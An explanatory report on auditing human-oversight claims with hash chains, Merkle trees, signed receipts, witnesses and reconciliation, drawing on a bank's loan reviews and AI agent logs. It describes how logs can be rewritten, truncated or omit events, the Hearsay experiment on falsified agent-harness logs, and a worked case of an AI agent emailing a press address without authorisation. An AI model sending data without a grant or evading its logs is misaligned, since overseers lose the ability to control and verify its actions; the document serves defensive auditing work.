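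A digital signature links the fingerprint to a signer. The signer creates the signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this record. Kainan and Hershman note that a valid signature does not show that the claims in the record are true or that the record includes every relevant fact. If the manager signed a false review, the signature would still be valid.

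A hash chain protects the order of the records as well as their contents. Each entry's hash covers the entry itself and the hash of the entry before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, a study of a system that approves or blocks the actions of AI agents, gives the rule as

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

where *e*ᵢ is entry number *i* in a standard form, ‖ means joining two pieces of data, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value.

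SHA-256 takes too long to compute by hand, but a toy formula behaves similarly. It multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. The starting hash is 50. Each entry is the case number followed by 1 if a person reviewed the refusal and 0 if nobody did.

| Case | Reviewed? | Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Yes | 1011 | 7 × 50 + 1011 = 1361 | 61 |
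| 102 | No | 1020 | 7 × 61 + 1020 = 1447 | 47 |
| 103 | Yes | 1031 | 7 × 47 + 1031 = 1360 | 60 |

Now suppose the manager changes case 102 to "reviewed", which makes the entry 1021. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 7 × 61 + 1021 = 1448, or 48. The log contains 47, so the edit has broken the chain at case 102.

The manager could replace the stored 47 with 48. The calculation for case 103 would then give 7 × 48 + 1031 = 1367, whose last two digits are 67, where the log contains 60. To hide the edit, the manager has to recompute every later hash. Here that is one more step, and a computer could do it quickly even for 40,000 entries. The rebuilt chain of 61, 48 and 67 is consistent, so an auditor who sees only the log cannot tell that it ever ended in 60.

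The manager could also delete case 103 altogether. The remaining chain ends in 47, and all its calculations are correct. *BioFirewall* (2026) explains that any shortened version of a valid chain in its own audit log is also valid. Its software can mix a secret key into the hashes, which stops someone who can edit the log but does not have the key. The bank would normally hold its own key, so this would stop a rogue clerk but not the bank.

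### Checkpoints and Merkle trees

The remedy is to give a checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest hash and the number of entries, to someone outside the bank. If the bank's supervisor had received "three entries, latest hash 60" that evening, neither the rebuilt chain nor the shortened one would match it, and the supervisor could check this without seeing any loan files.

A checkpoint protects only the entries that existed when the bank sent it. Shaw's exported logs contained up to several hundred entries that no checkpoint yet covered, and a dishonest administrator could have deleted those without leaving a trace. Sending checkpoints more often leaves fewer entries uncovered.

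The outside party can be a regulator, an auditor, a timestamping service or a public blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated from trial transactions on a blockchain test network that publishing checkpoints for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30. In their tests, the full system detected all the edits, deletions, reorderings and conflicting copies, with no false alarms. They consider a public blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties have not agreed on a neutral intermediary. For a supervised bank, the supervisor is an obvious candidate for that role.

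Checking one entry in a hash chain can require processing the whole log. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing each record, then combining the hashes in pairs until one remains, called the root. With four records A, B, C and D, the tree combines the hashes of A and B into one hash and those of C and D into another, then combines these two into the root. To prove that C is in the tree, the bank supplies C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor recomputes the root and compares it with the checkpoint.

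An inclusion proof stays short as the log grows. For a log of 40,000 refusals it needs 16 hashes, and the bank can use it to prove that one applicant's record is in the log without revealing the other 39,999. The proof does not establish that the log contains every refusal.

### A perfect log with a missing event

Suppose the refusal in case 102 went out by a route that the log did not cover, so the log contained only cases 101 and 103. The calculation for case 103 would be 7 × 61 + 1031 = 1458, giving a hash of 58. The chain of 61 and 58 would pass every check. If the supervisor received "two entries, latest hash 58", the checkpoint would match too.

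The log in this example has integrity because nobody altered an entry after the software wrote it, but it lacks completeness because a relevant event was never recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives a short proof that sealing a log cannot establish its completeness. An unrecorded action changes neither the signed entries nor the checkpoints made from them, so the evidence is identical whether or not the action took place.

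The audit trail is therefore much better at disproving the bank's claim than at proving it. One authentic record of an unreviewed refusal disproves the claim that every refusal was reviewed. Supporting the claim requires independent records that would include any unreviewed refusal, such as the mailing system's list of refusal letters.

Entries can also go missing by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* measured how many records were lost when several processes wrote to one log file at the same time. Two processes silently lost 9.66 per cent of the records, and eight lost 31.32 per cent. The software that read the log also skipped damaged lines without warning unless it was set to count them. A bank whose review software had this fault could lose the records of thousands of genuine reviews while its log still looked orderly.

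### The Hearsay experiment

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what outsiders can learn from a log that the monitored software writes about itself. They used AI coding agents, each run by software called a harness, which passes messages between the AI model and its tools and also records the run.

The researchers ran five harnesses on fourteen programming tasks, with at most seven minutes per run. Outside each harness, they kept a ledger of every message to and from the model, every process that started and every file that changed. They could then look for entries that appeared in the ledger but not in the harness's log, and the reverse.

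The central test used one harness, with a hash chain over its own log. In 14 runs the log left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it included a sentence the model never produced. Comparison with the outside ledger flagged all 28 false logs, while the hash chain flagged none.

The hash chain's failure was predictable, since it sealed whatever the harness wrote. The ledger's perfect score calls for more caution because the researchers knew in advance what was false. They therefore ran harder tests, applying the checks to one unfamiliar record at a time. In one test, they fixed all the rules before the records existed, and the checks caught 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

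Another test covered 115 altered records in five formats, and the checks caught 109. This result is weaker because the checks also flagged 37 of the 115 originals under the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand. That number fell to one only after the researchers had read the records and added more exemptions.

Careful reading was much less reliable than checking against the ledger. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49 per cent of altered records as altered, along with 5 per cent of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85 per cent of altered records but also 42 per cent of the originals. Human readers, with three judging each record and the majority deciding, flagged 37 per cent of altered records and 10 per cent of the originals. Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether a log was faithful, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply and 5 of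 the 13 faithful ones.

The ledger also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several together, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5 as the model, 19 of 28 runs had gaps of this kind. Across all the harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

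Dai and colleagues examined the code of sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software. Their own ledger has a similar weakness, because an operator who controls it can rewrite it. To check for rewriting, they obtained the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly.

These were short programming tasks with no human reviewers. The finding about hash chains still applies directly to a bank's review log, because a chain works the same way whatever its entries describe. The ledger is harder to transfer because it relies on recording the message an agent must send to its model before it can act. A loan officer who reads a payslip and thinks about it sends no message that an outside ledger could record.

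### Receipts from the service on the other end

Some of a reviewer's work does involve other organisations, and they could keep records of it. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes this for AI agents. The service that an agent calls, such as a payment provider or a database, signs a receipt for what it observed. The process runs as follows:

1. The service checks the agent's authorisation and carries out or refuses the request.
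2. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the data that it received and returned.
3. It encrypts the receipt for the agent's owner and signs it with the service's own key.
4. It publishes the receipt in a public Merkle-tree log, which independent witnesses co-sign, and receives an inclusion proof.

The owner can later find the receipts, check the signatures and decrypt the contents. Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge a receipt, because neither has the service's key.

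If the bank's officers had to fetch the applicant's file from a credit bureau before upholding a refusal, the bureau's receipt would show that someone with the bank's authorisation had requested the file at 10:14. It would not show that the officer read it. The bank would hold the decryption key, so an auditor would need the bank's cooperation to see the contents.

Receipts take little computing time or storage. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28, excluding the time to send it to a public log. Each receipt took up less than half a kilobyte.

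Receipts may not give a complete record of what an agent did. An agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts, and a service can collude with the operator to issue false ones. A log could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and the owner would not know about the rest because each of the ten would pass every check. Figuera suggests publishing to several independent logs or downloading a whole log and searching it, but neither helps if the service never issued a receipt.

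The larger obstacle is that services have no particular reason to take part. Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero. A bank could ask its suppliers to implement receipts, but for now an auditor should not expect to find them.

### Answers that arrive before the record is safe

Even a system that accurately logs every case can lose records if it confirms that a record is saved before writing it to permanent storage. The review software might display "Decision saved" while the record exists only in the computer's temporary memory. If the computer crashes a moment later, the refusal still goes ahead, but the evidence that it was reviewed is lost.

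*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that checks each request to an AI system against a policy, records the decision and returns a signed receipt. The receipt shows whether the record had reached permanent storage when the prototype answered. The paper also measures the overhead of waiting for permanent storage before answering.

| When the prototype answers | Median delay | Decisions per second |
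|---|---|---|
| After writing the record, before it is safely on disk | 141.9 microseconds | 27,193 |
| After the disk confirms the record | 16.0 milliseconds | about 242 |

These figures come from one Apple computer running four parallel workers. Waiting for the disk made each decision more than a hundred times slower. Adding workers did not help, because the prototype writes records one at a time to keep them in order.

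The slower setting, at 242 records a second, is still far faster than human review requires. The bank could store a year's 40,000 refusals in under three minutes. A bank that records its loan reviews therefore does not face the trade-off that a company faces when its AI agents take thousands of actions a second.

Shaw tested whether a decision system loses records if it answers only after storing each decision and refuses to answer when it cannot store one. Over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or disconnected parts of the system in 13 ways. Every decision that reached a client was in the log.

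For comparison, Shaw set the database to confirm records before they were on disk. Five database crashes then destroyed the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each crash. All the hash chains still passed their checks because they had only become shorter. Shaw found the losses only by comparing the log with the clients' own records of the answers.

The safe setting produced a different discrepancy. The log contained 287 decisions for requests that never got an answer, and another 4,548 answers arrived after the client's two-second deadline. So an auditor cannot assume that a recorded decision took effect, which is another reason for the bank to log when the letter went out.

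An operator also has to choose what happens when the system cannot write a record. Shaw's system can block the action or, by default, let it proceed and leave a marker that a decision is missing. Blocking seems better for loan refusals, because the refusal letter can usually wait an hour.

### Retention and the privacy of reviewers

Records must also be kept long enough for an auditor to examine them. Under the European Commission's *Article 26* text, deployers must keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute's copy of Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Banks must keep the logs with the documentation that financial-services law requires.

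Logs kept for only the six-month minimum can't support a claim about a whole year. An auditor who arrived in February 2029 to examine reviews from 2028 would find no logs from before August. The duty to keep logs may also not cover some of the most useful evidence. If officers type their reasons into separate case-management software, those notes may not count as logs that the AI system generated.

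Keeping records longer means holding more personal data about applicants, but deleting an old entry would break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what AI agents may do, encrypts the sensitive contents and bases its hashes on fingerprints and decisions rather than on those contents. When the retention period ends, it erases the encrypted contents but keeps the rest of the entry, so the chain still passes its checks.

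Brömme recommends keeping sensitive records inside the organisation and giving outsiders only hashes or similar commitments. But Beshane points out that hashes do not protect fields with few possible values. An outsider who has the hash of a field that contains either "upheld" or "overturned" can hash both words and see which one matches.

A log of L. Meyer's name, decisions and time spent on each case also documents one employee's pace and judgement in detail. A manager could use it to find officers who approve everything in ten seconds, or to pressure those who overrule the software too often. Officers who know that the bank times them may leave files open while they do something else, which would make the log less useful as evidence.

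The AI Act requires employers to inform workers who will be subject to a high-risk system at work. A bank officer who reviews a credit-scoring system's output is not obviously subject to it, so the bank should not rely on that notice to cover its log of the officer's reviews. General data-protection law still applies to records about identifiable employees.

The bank could limit the intrusion by replacing names with stable codes and storing the list of names separately. An auditor could then see that one reviewer handled 300 cases in a morning without learning who the reviewer was. The auditor would still need some names to check that the reviewers existed and had the right training. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so the bank could disclose fifty sampled reviews and keep the others closed. This works only if the bank discloses the individual keys, because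 anyone with the key for a whole batch can read every review in it.

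## Who co-signs and what each signature vouches for

A co-signature is a second signature on a decision, record or report, by someone other than its author. Figuera traces the idea to Mesopotamian contracts of around 3000 BCE, which witnesses marked with their own seals. At the bank, a second officer might sign a loan refusal, an outside organisation might sign the checkpoints of the review log, or the head of internal audit might sign the annual statement that a person reviews every refusal. These signatures vouch for different things, even though the bank could describe them all as "independently verified". A second officer who reworked one application can't vouch for the other 39,999, and the outside organisation learns nothing about the loan officers by comparing two hashes.

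### Two people on one decision

The EU AI Act's two-person check applies only to remote biometric identification. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Each must have the necessary competence, training and authority.

The rule covers face recognition only when it is remote, as when software matches people in CCTV images against a database of internet pictures without their involvement. The European Commission gives the example of a stadium gate where cameras look for banned visitors. This does not count as remote, because visitors actively step in front of the system.

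EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person requirement by treating it as disproportionate. A wrong match in these fields can lead to arrest or deportation, so the exemption may remove the second check from some of the cases that need it most.

According to *Recital 73*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the two people may work for the same organisation, one of them may be the person operating the system, and automatic log entries for the two verifications could be sufficient. But someone reading the log would accept two entries four seconds apart even if the second person had only watched the first one decide. The second signature is separate evidence only if each person compared the images before learning the other's answer. Software can help by hiding the first answer until the second person has saved theirs.

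The Act places duties on the provider and the deployer rather than on the two employees. A careless employee might face discipline at work, but someone harmed by a wrong match would normally make a claim against the organisation.

### The arithmetic of two reviewers

The two-person rule does not cover credit scoring, but the bank could adopt one voluntarily. Suppose its software wrongly refuses 100 applicants, and each of two officers misses 20 per cent of wrong refusals. The first officer leaves 20 undetected. If the second officer's misses are independent of the first's, the second misses 20 per cent of those 20, so four errors get past both:

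0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04

If the second officer misses exactly the same errors as the first, all 20 get through. The number that get through depends on how often the second officer misses an error that the first missed.

| Chance that the second officer also misses an error the first missed | Errors that both miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 4 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 80% | 16 |
| 100% (misses coincide) | 20 |

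Keeping the officers apart does not guarantee independence in this sense. For example, ten of the 100 wrong refusals might have happened because a payslip never reached the file, so neither officer could spot them. If each officer also independently misses ten of the other 90, each misses 20 in total, and about 11 get past both. That is nearly three times the four expected from multiplying their miss rates. Phoning the applicants would help more with the missing payslips than adding a third officer.

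The bank also has to decide what happens when the officers disagree. Under the biometric rule, both people must confirm a match, so either can veto it. If the bank applied the same rule to loans, a refusal would stand only if both officers upheld it. This would catch more wrong refusals, but either officer could also overturn a correct one by mistake, so the bank would make more bad loans.

### Experiments on double-checking

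Much of the evidence on second checks comes from hospitals, where two nurses often have to check a medicine before one of them gives it. In *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, Westbrook (2026) summarises this research and argues for ending mandatory double-checks. Westbrook took part in the main studies and now campaigns for that change.

One of them observed 298 nurses giving more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required independent double-checks for nearly 70 per cent of the doses, but only 1 per cent of those checks were independent. In 93 per cent, the nurses shared information as they checked. The researchers found no association between double-checking and fewer or less severe errors. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking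 and 2.98 with single-checking, but whose authors doubted that the difference mattered clinically.

Westbrook and colleagues also ran a simulation trial with planted errors, in which 82 nurses worked both alone and in pairs that had to check independently. Single checks caught 66.3 per cent of the errors and double-checks caught 77.7 per cent. If the nurses had missed errors independently, and no more often than they did alone, the pairs would have caught about 89 per cent. The second check therefore added roughly half as much as it would have under those conditions.

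One reason was social loafing, the tendency to make less effort on a shared task. Westbrook reports that nurses were 10 per cent less likely to detect a planted error when working in pairs. This figure is for each nurse, so a pair could still do better overall. The second check benefited only nurses with at least five years' experience, whose detection rate rose from 63.2 to 82.5 per cent. The rate for less experienced nurses fell from 73.0 to 67.0 per cent, which could be due to chance.

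Loafing also affects people who monitor machines. In a laboratory experiment on automation, participants with a partner cross-checked the system less often than participants working alone. Two partners together did not cross-check it significantly more often than one person alone.

The signatures may show none of this. In *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that a documented second check may not have been independent, and that studies often measure compliance from the documentation. They also note that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. A bank that has trainees countersign the head of lending's decisions should expect the same difficulty.

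*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where two nurses had to "sign for" each medicine. They met the requirement by checking together, which the researchers considered "performative at best". One nurse saw no need to repeat the full check when the dose had not changed: "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A loan officer who has upheld thirty similar refusals in a morning may well reason the same way.

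Fingerprint examination is closer to the biometric rule, and its results are more encouraging. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), 156 examiners judged candidates that an FBI computer search had returned for fingerprints of unknown origin. When the prints came from different people, examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.2 per cent of responses. No two examiners made the same false match, so a second examiner would probably have stopped those errors. However, one participant made most of the false matches, so the result may reflect that person more than examiners in general.

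Second examiners would have helped less with missed matches. When the prints came from the same person, examiners wrongly ruled out a match in 4.2 per cent of responses, and other examiners reproduced 15 per cent of those mistakes. If the errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 4 per cent, so some pairs of prints were evidently hard for everyone.

Discussion between the two reviewers can also improve accuracy. Dowsett and Burton (2015), in *Unfamiliar face matching*, found across four experiments that pairs matched faces more accurately than individuals, generally because they adopted the better partner's answer. Two signatures may therefore vouch for only one person's judgement. An organisation could have each person record an answer before they talk, then record the joint decision, so that an auditor could see how often the second person changed the decision.

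### Witnesses who sign the log

An operator that controls its own log could keep two versions. The bank might send an insurer a log in which nobody reviewed case 102 and send its supervisor one in which L. Meyer reviewed it. Each version could have a valid hash chain and signed checkpoints, and the insurer and the supervisor would not notice the difference unless they compared copies.

Witnesses remove the need for readers to compare copies themselves. Figuera credits the approach to CoSi, a 2016 protocol in which a diverse group of witnesses validates a statement before anyone accepts it. For a log stored as a Merkle tree, the process could run as follows:

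1. The bank sends each witness a new checkpoint, containing the number of entries and the root hash.
2. The witness retrieves the last checkpoint it signed and asks the bank for a consistency proof. This is a short list of hashes showing that the new log begins with all the old entries, unchanged and in the same order.
3. If the proof is correct, the witness signs and stores the new checkpoint. Otherwise it refuses.
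4. A relying party accepts the checkpoint only if it carries enough signatures from witnesses that the relying party trusts.

If the bank has five witnesses and needs only two signatures, it could show one history to two witnesses and a different history to another two. All four would sign honestly, because none would have seen both. Requiring three signatures prevents this, since any two groups of three would share at least one witness, and an honest witness would refuse to sign the second history.

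More generally, if a checkpoint needs *k* signatures from *n* witnesses, and *k* is more than half of *n*, two conflicting histories can both be accepted only if at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses sign both. With four signatures out of five, three witnesses would have to cheat. But under this stricter rule, the bank could not get a new checkpoint accepted while two witnesses were offline.

The witnesses check only hashes and never see the loan files. Their signatures show that the bank has kept to one history, but that history may still contain false reviews or omit real refusals. A witness would therefore not normally be liable for the quality of the loan reviews, although a contract could make it liable for signing conflicting checkpoints.

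The calculation also assumes that each witness can refuse to sign independently of the others. If one cloud company runs all five, a single administrator may be able to make them all sign. Figuera describes a product, Pipelock, that signs records of an AI agent's actions from a separate process. The operator still runs that process, and independent third-party witnesses were only on the product's roadmap. Five companies with different names may also have the same owner, so a relying party should ask who owns and administers each witness.

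### Signatures on a report

A countersignature on the bank's annual statement covers far more than one on a single refusal, but the signer may have examined much less. An executive might see a one-page summary listing 40,000 refusals, 40,000 reviews and no exceptions. The executive's signature shows that a senior person accepted the statement, but it adds little evidence about the reviews unless the executive also checked the records behind the totals.

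Personal liability can give an executive a reason to check a statement before signing it, as it does for US executives who certify financial reports. The AI Act does not require an executive to countersign the bank's statement about its loan reviews, so any personal liability would have to come from other law or the executive's contract.

Internal auditors are better placed to test the claim because they usually have access to the records and experience in sampling them. If an auditor traced a sample of refusals to their reviews, the auditor's signature could support a conclusion about whether the control operated. For an insurer, though, this is still a first-party assessment.

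*AI Governance Verified* (Hillier, 2026) proposes a scheme in which an outside "issuing partner" co-issues a signed record of how an organisation governed its AI over a set period. Hillier, who works for Certisyn, submitted the proposal as an Internet-Draft, the format for working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF has not endorsed this individual draft, and the August 2026 version expires on 13 February 2027.

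The scheme's operator designates the issuing partners. A partner must show that it can assess eight areas of AI governance and that it is independent of the organisation for that engagement. It must disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and cannot be the vendor, integrator or operator of the AI systems it assesses. The record names the partner and lists the organisation's claims, the categories of evidence, and how well the claims matched each category.

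If the partner later discovers falsified evidence or undisclosed incidents, it can revoke the record. The register then shows the revocation and the type of reason, and the original stays visible. This helps insurers that check the register, but the draft gives the partner no stated obligation to insurers that relied on the record before the revocation.

The draft specifies who may sign in much more detail than the work required before signing. It excludes the scoring method from its scope and does not specify how many records the partner must open or whether they must talk to any reviewers. The same claims and evidence must produce the same result under the same version of the protocol, but an outsider cannot confirm that they do without the evidence and the scoring method.

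Hillier also treats human oversight indirectly. As evidence for Article 14, Hillier points to the areas covering access control and incident response, and to the containment of AI systems during testing. A bank could have good evidence on all three without showing that anyone reviewed case 102.

### Why the signer's procedures have to be public

An outside countersignature may lack the stated criteria and reported conclusion that an audit requires, yet it can still look like the result of one. Even a limited assurance report under ISAE 3000 must summarise the work behind it. Without that summary, a relying party cannot tell whether the countersigner spent a month examining records or an hour talking to the head of lending.

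Suppose 800 of the bank's 40,000 refusals, or 2 per cent, had no review. A countersigner who checked ten refusals at random would have an 82 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). For one who checked 200, the chance would be only about 2 per cent. Either, having found nothing, could truthfully write, "We checked a sample of refusals and found no exceptions."

Publishing the procedures lets the insurer tell these two signatures apart. The countersigner should state the sample size, how it chose the cases, which original records it opened, and how many exceptions would have led it to refuse to sign. The cases should come from outside the review log, which may omit unreviewed refusals. The countersigner should publish the procedures before starting work, because otherwise it could defend whatever it did as sufficient. Langer and colleagues identify this problem in audits without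 concrete standards.

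## Checking the data behind an oversight claim

An auditor has to know what would count as an exception before examining 200 of the bank's refusals. Otherwise, when the auditor finds an awkward case, the bank can argue that a click on "Confirm refusal" was a review, or that a refusal it later reversed does not belong in the total. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, from October 2026, offers a method for settling such points in advance. Its examples concern AI agents, but most of the method also applies to a review desk.

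### What makes a claim auditable

The paper calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

1. the policy, with its version number
2. the actions and the period that the claim covers
3. the records needed to check it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
4. the decision rule, which sets out what evidence leads to which verdict

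"A person reviews every loan refusal" specifies none of these properly. The bank could rewrite it like this:

> Between 1 January and 31 December 2026, a loan officer recorded a decision on every refused consumer-loan application before the refusal letter went out, as version 5 of our review policy requires. The review software logs the decisions, and the mailing system logs the letters. This statement is false if any refusal letter went out without an earlier recorded decision.

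The new version is narrower because it leaves out business loans and guarantees only that a decision is recorded, not that it is made carefully. An insurer might find that disappointing but could at least check the claim.

Before accountants accept an engagement under ISAE 3000, they ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the evidence. The definition adapts these two questions. It adds the names of the writers because the value of a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it.

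An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy. The claim is "contradicted" if the records show that at least one action within its scope broke the policy. It is "supported" if the records show that they captured every action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.

Unlike an ISAE 3000 report, these verdicts do not allow for immaterial exceptions, so a bank that expects a few should claim "at least 99.9 per cent" instead of "every".

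### One claim in five states of the evidence

The paper works through an invented case in which a firm's AI agent summarises the documents in a case folder and emails them. The firm states that "a person approves every external email".

The auditable version of the claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of a policy called P-7. Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a grant before the email goes out. A grant is a permission that a separate authorisation server issues and records. It must include the recipient and the hash of the attachment, though one grant may list several documents for the same recipient.

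The agent writes its own log, the authorisation server logs the grants, and a mail gateway, which every external email passes through, logs the deliveries.

Suppose first that the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any address and includes an approval step. Allowing any address is a weakness because the task involves only one outside lawyer. But the configuration does not record what the agent sent, so the auditor cannot tell whether the claim about March is true.

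The auditor then obtains the three logs and looks up an email from 4 March. The server recorded a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the email four seconds later with the same recipient and attachment hash, so this email complied with P-7. The claim still lacks support until the auditor has matched every other delivery in March to a grant.

On 6 March the agent emailed a document to a press address, and the gateway recorded the delivery. The agent's log records a click on a confirmation in its own chat window but does not name a grant. The server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant for this email either. The records therefore contradict the claim, whatever the person who clicked may have intended.

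The auditor's fourth piece of evidence is an email with no grant in the agent's log. The firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. The lost log may have contained an approval, so the verdict on this email is undecidable. The auditor reports the loss as a separate record-keeping failure.

The auditor finds that the agent's log has valid signatures and an intact hash chain, but lists three emails where the gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the extra email by an unlogged route, or its log may have dropped the entry. A person may also have used the agent's account, in which case the claim doesn't cover the email. The auditor can't decide whether the claim covers it until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent it.

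The press email alone settles the claim about March. The inconclusive findings are still useful, because each shows what the firm needs to record next time.

Nobody knows yet how reliably auditors would apply the method. The paper suggests a test in which researchers plant violations in complete records, delete some fields or whole logs, and count the wrong verdicts, but it reports no results from such a test.

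### Why support needs more than contradiction

Thousands of approved emails could not support the firm's claim without further evidence, although one unapproved email was enough to contradict it. The paper proves this by comparing two possible versions of what happened in March.

In the first version, the agent sends emails A and B, and a person approves both. In the second, it also sends email C without approval and leaves C out of its log. The log lists A and B in both versions, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

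A log of approved emails cannot show that every email was approved, however long it is. Even if it lists 40,000 emails, there could be one more that nobody approved or recorded. The Hearsay experiment showed that signatures and hash chains do not solve this problem.

The same argument applies to the approvals. If only the agent's software recorded that a person approved email A, the same entry could exist even if nobody had approved it.

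A single email can contradict the claim. If the gateway delivered C and a complete log of grants contains none for it, then C lacked approval in every history that fits the records. Additional approved emails cannot change that, and neither can gaps elsewhere in the logs. The log of grants must be complete because the evidence of a violation is a missing grant.

To support the claim, the auditor needs a record that is written outside the control of the agent and its team and would have contained C if the agent had sent it. Even that may not be enough, because if some emails can bypass the gateway, its log could omit C too.

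The proof also assumes that independent writers record events accurately. The paper counts the firm's own mail gateway as independent if another team runs it. That may satisfy managers who want to check one team against another, but to an insurer the whole firm is the operator, and both teams answer to the same executives. An insurer checking the bank would do better with an outside record, such as a printing company's list of the refusal letters it posted.

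### A click on "confirm" and an authorisation

The press email had a confirmation but no authorisation. The confirmation was a click that the agent's own interface recorded, and it shows only that someone using a certain account pressed a button. If the agent had then swapped the attachment or changed the recipient, the record could have looked the same.

A grant under P-7 lists the recipient and the attachment's hash, and the agent does not write the grant. If the agent swaps the attachment after approval, the hash that the gateway computes no longer matches the one in the grant.

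*AI-Auth* (Kasselman, 2026), an Internet-Draft on how AI agents prove their identity and obtain permissions, makes the same distinction. Under the draft, an agent must not treat a click in its own interface as sufficient authorisation. It must tie the click to a grant from the authorisation server, which can ask the person for approval through a separate channel, such as a notification on their phone. The draft also describes tokens that cover a single transaction, so an agent with permission for one payment cannot reuse it for a larger amount.

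Its minimum list of audit fields is less strict. The list includes the action requested and the authorisation decision, but not the recipient or the content. A firm that logged only the minimum could show that the server had allowed an email, but not where it went.

Suppose L. Meyer at the bank clicks "Confirm refusal" on application 102 at 10:15. A new payslip arrives at 11:00, the software recalculates the score, and the letter sent at 16:02 gives a reason Meyer never saw. The log would still show Meyer's confirmation, but if the approval included a hash of the letter, the mailing system could detect the change and hold the letter back.

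An approval also has to come in time. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checkpoint after a message has gone out records consent too late. Of the 63 public papers and documents about AI agents they examined, 37 clearly showed monitoring traces, but only six clearly showed where the checkpoints were. The agents in the rest may have had suitable checkpoints, but a buyer could not have told from the documents.

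A click or a grant doesn't show that the person understood what they approved. Asking for more approvals can make this worse. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant requests lead to habituation and superficial consent. P-7 deals with this by allowing one approval for a batch of documents, but that would work poorly for loan refusals because each applicant needs a separate judgement.

### When a necessary field is missing

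*Auditable Claims* builds on the framework in *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which proves that one missing field can make a rule undecidable, however many events the log contains. If the bank's policy requires a decision before the letter goes out, but the log doesn't record decision times, even 40,000 entries cannot show whether the bank followed the policy.

Nian and colleagues measure coverage and fidelity separately. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, and fidelity is the share of required fields that an auditor can recover for each action. A log with a line for every refusal but no reviewer names has full coverage and poor fidelity. A bank that advertises "100 per cent of refusals logged" is describing only coverage.

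Axon's Draft One, for example, drafts police reports from body-camera audio. The officer has to sign a statement that they have reviewed the draft and made the necessary edits. In July 2025, EFF, a US digital-rights group that opposes this use of AI, reported that the software did not keep the draft, so nobody could later compare it with the final report to see what the officer had changed. An Axon product manager had said publicly that this was "by design", to spare customers additional disclosure problems.

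Some departments could not list these reports. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure in each report, and a keyword search found more than 3,000 from a period of about four months. Without the disclosure, an auditor would have had no list to sample from.

California has since legislated on both problems. The governor signed SB 524 on 10 October 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The law's text in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as the official report, with an audit trail that identifies who used the AI. An auditor could then count the edits, but a draft with no edits would remain ambiguous, because the officer may have found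 nothing to correct or may not have read it.

### Matching records in both directions

Once the records exist, the auditor can reconcile them, which means matching two separately written records of the same events in both directions. At the bank, the auditor would first look for an earlier review of the application behind each refusal letter, to find refusals that nobody reviewed. The auditor would then look for a letter matching each review that upheld a refusal. If there is no letter, the review could be an invention, or the bank may have failed to tell the applicant.

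Comparing totals is quicker but unreliable, so the auditor has to match individual cases. If the log contains 60 duplicates, the bank could have 1,000 letters and 1,000 logged reviews even though 60 letters have no review.

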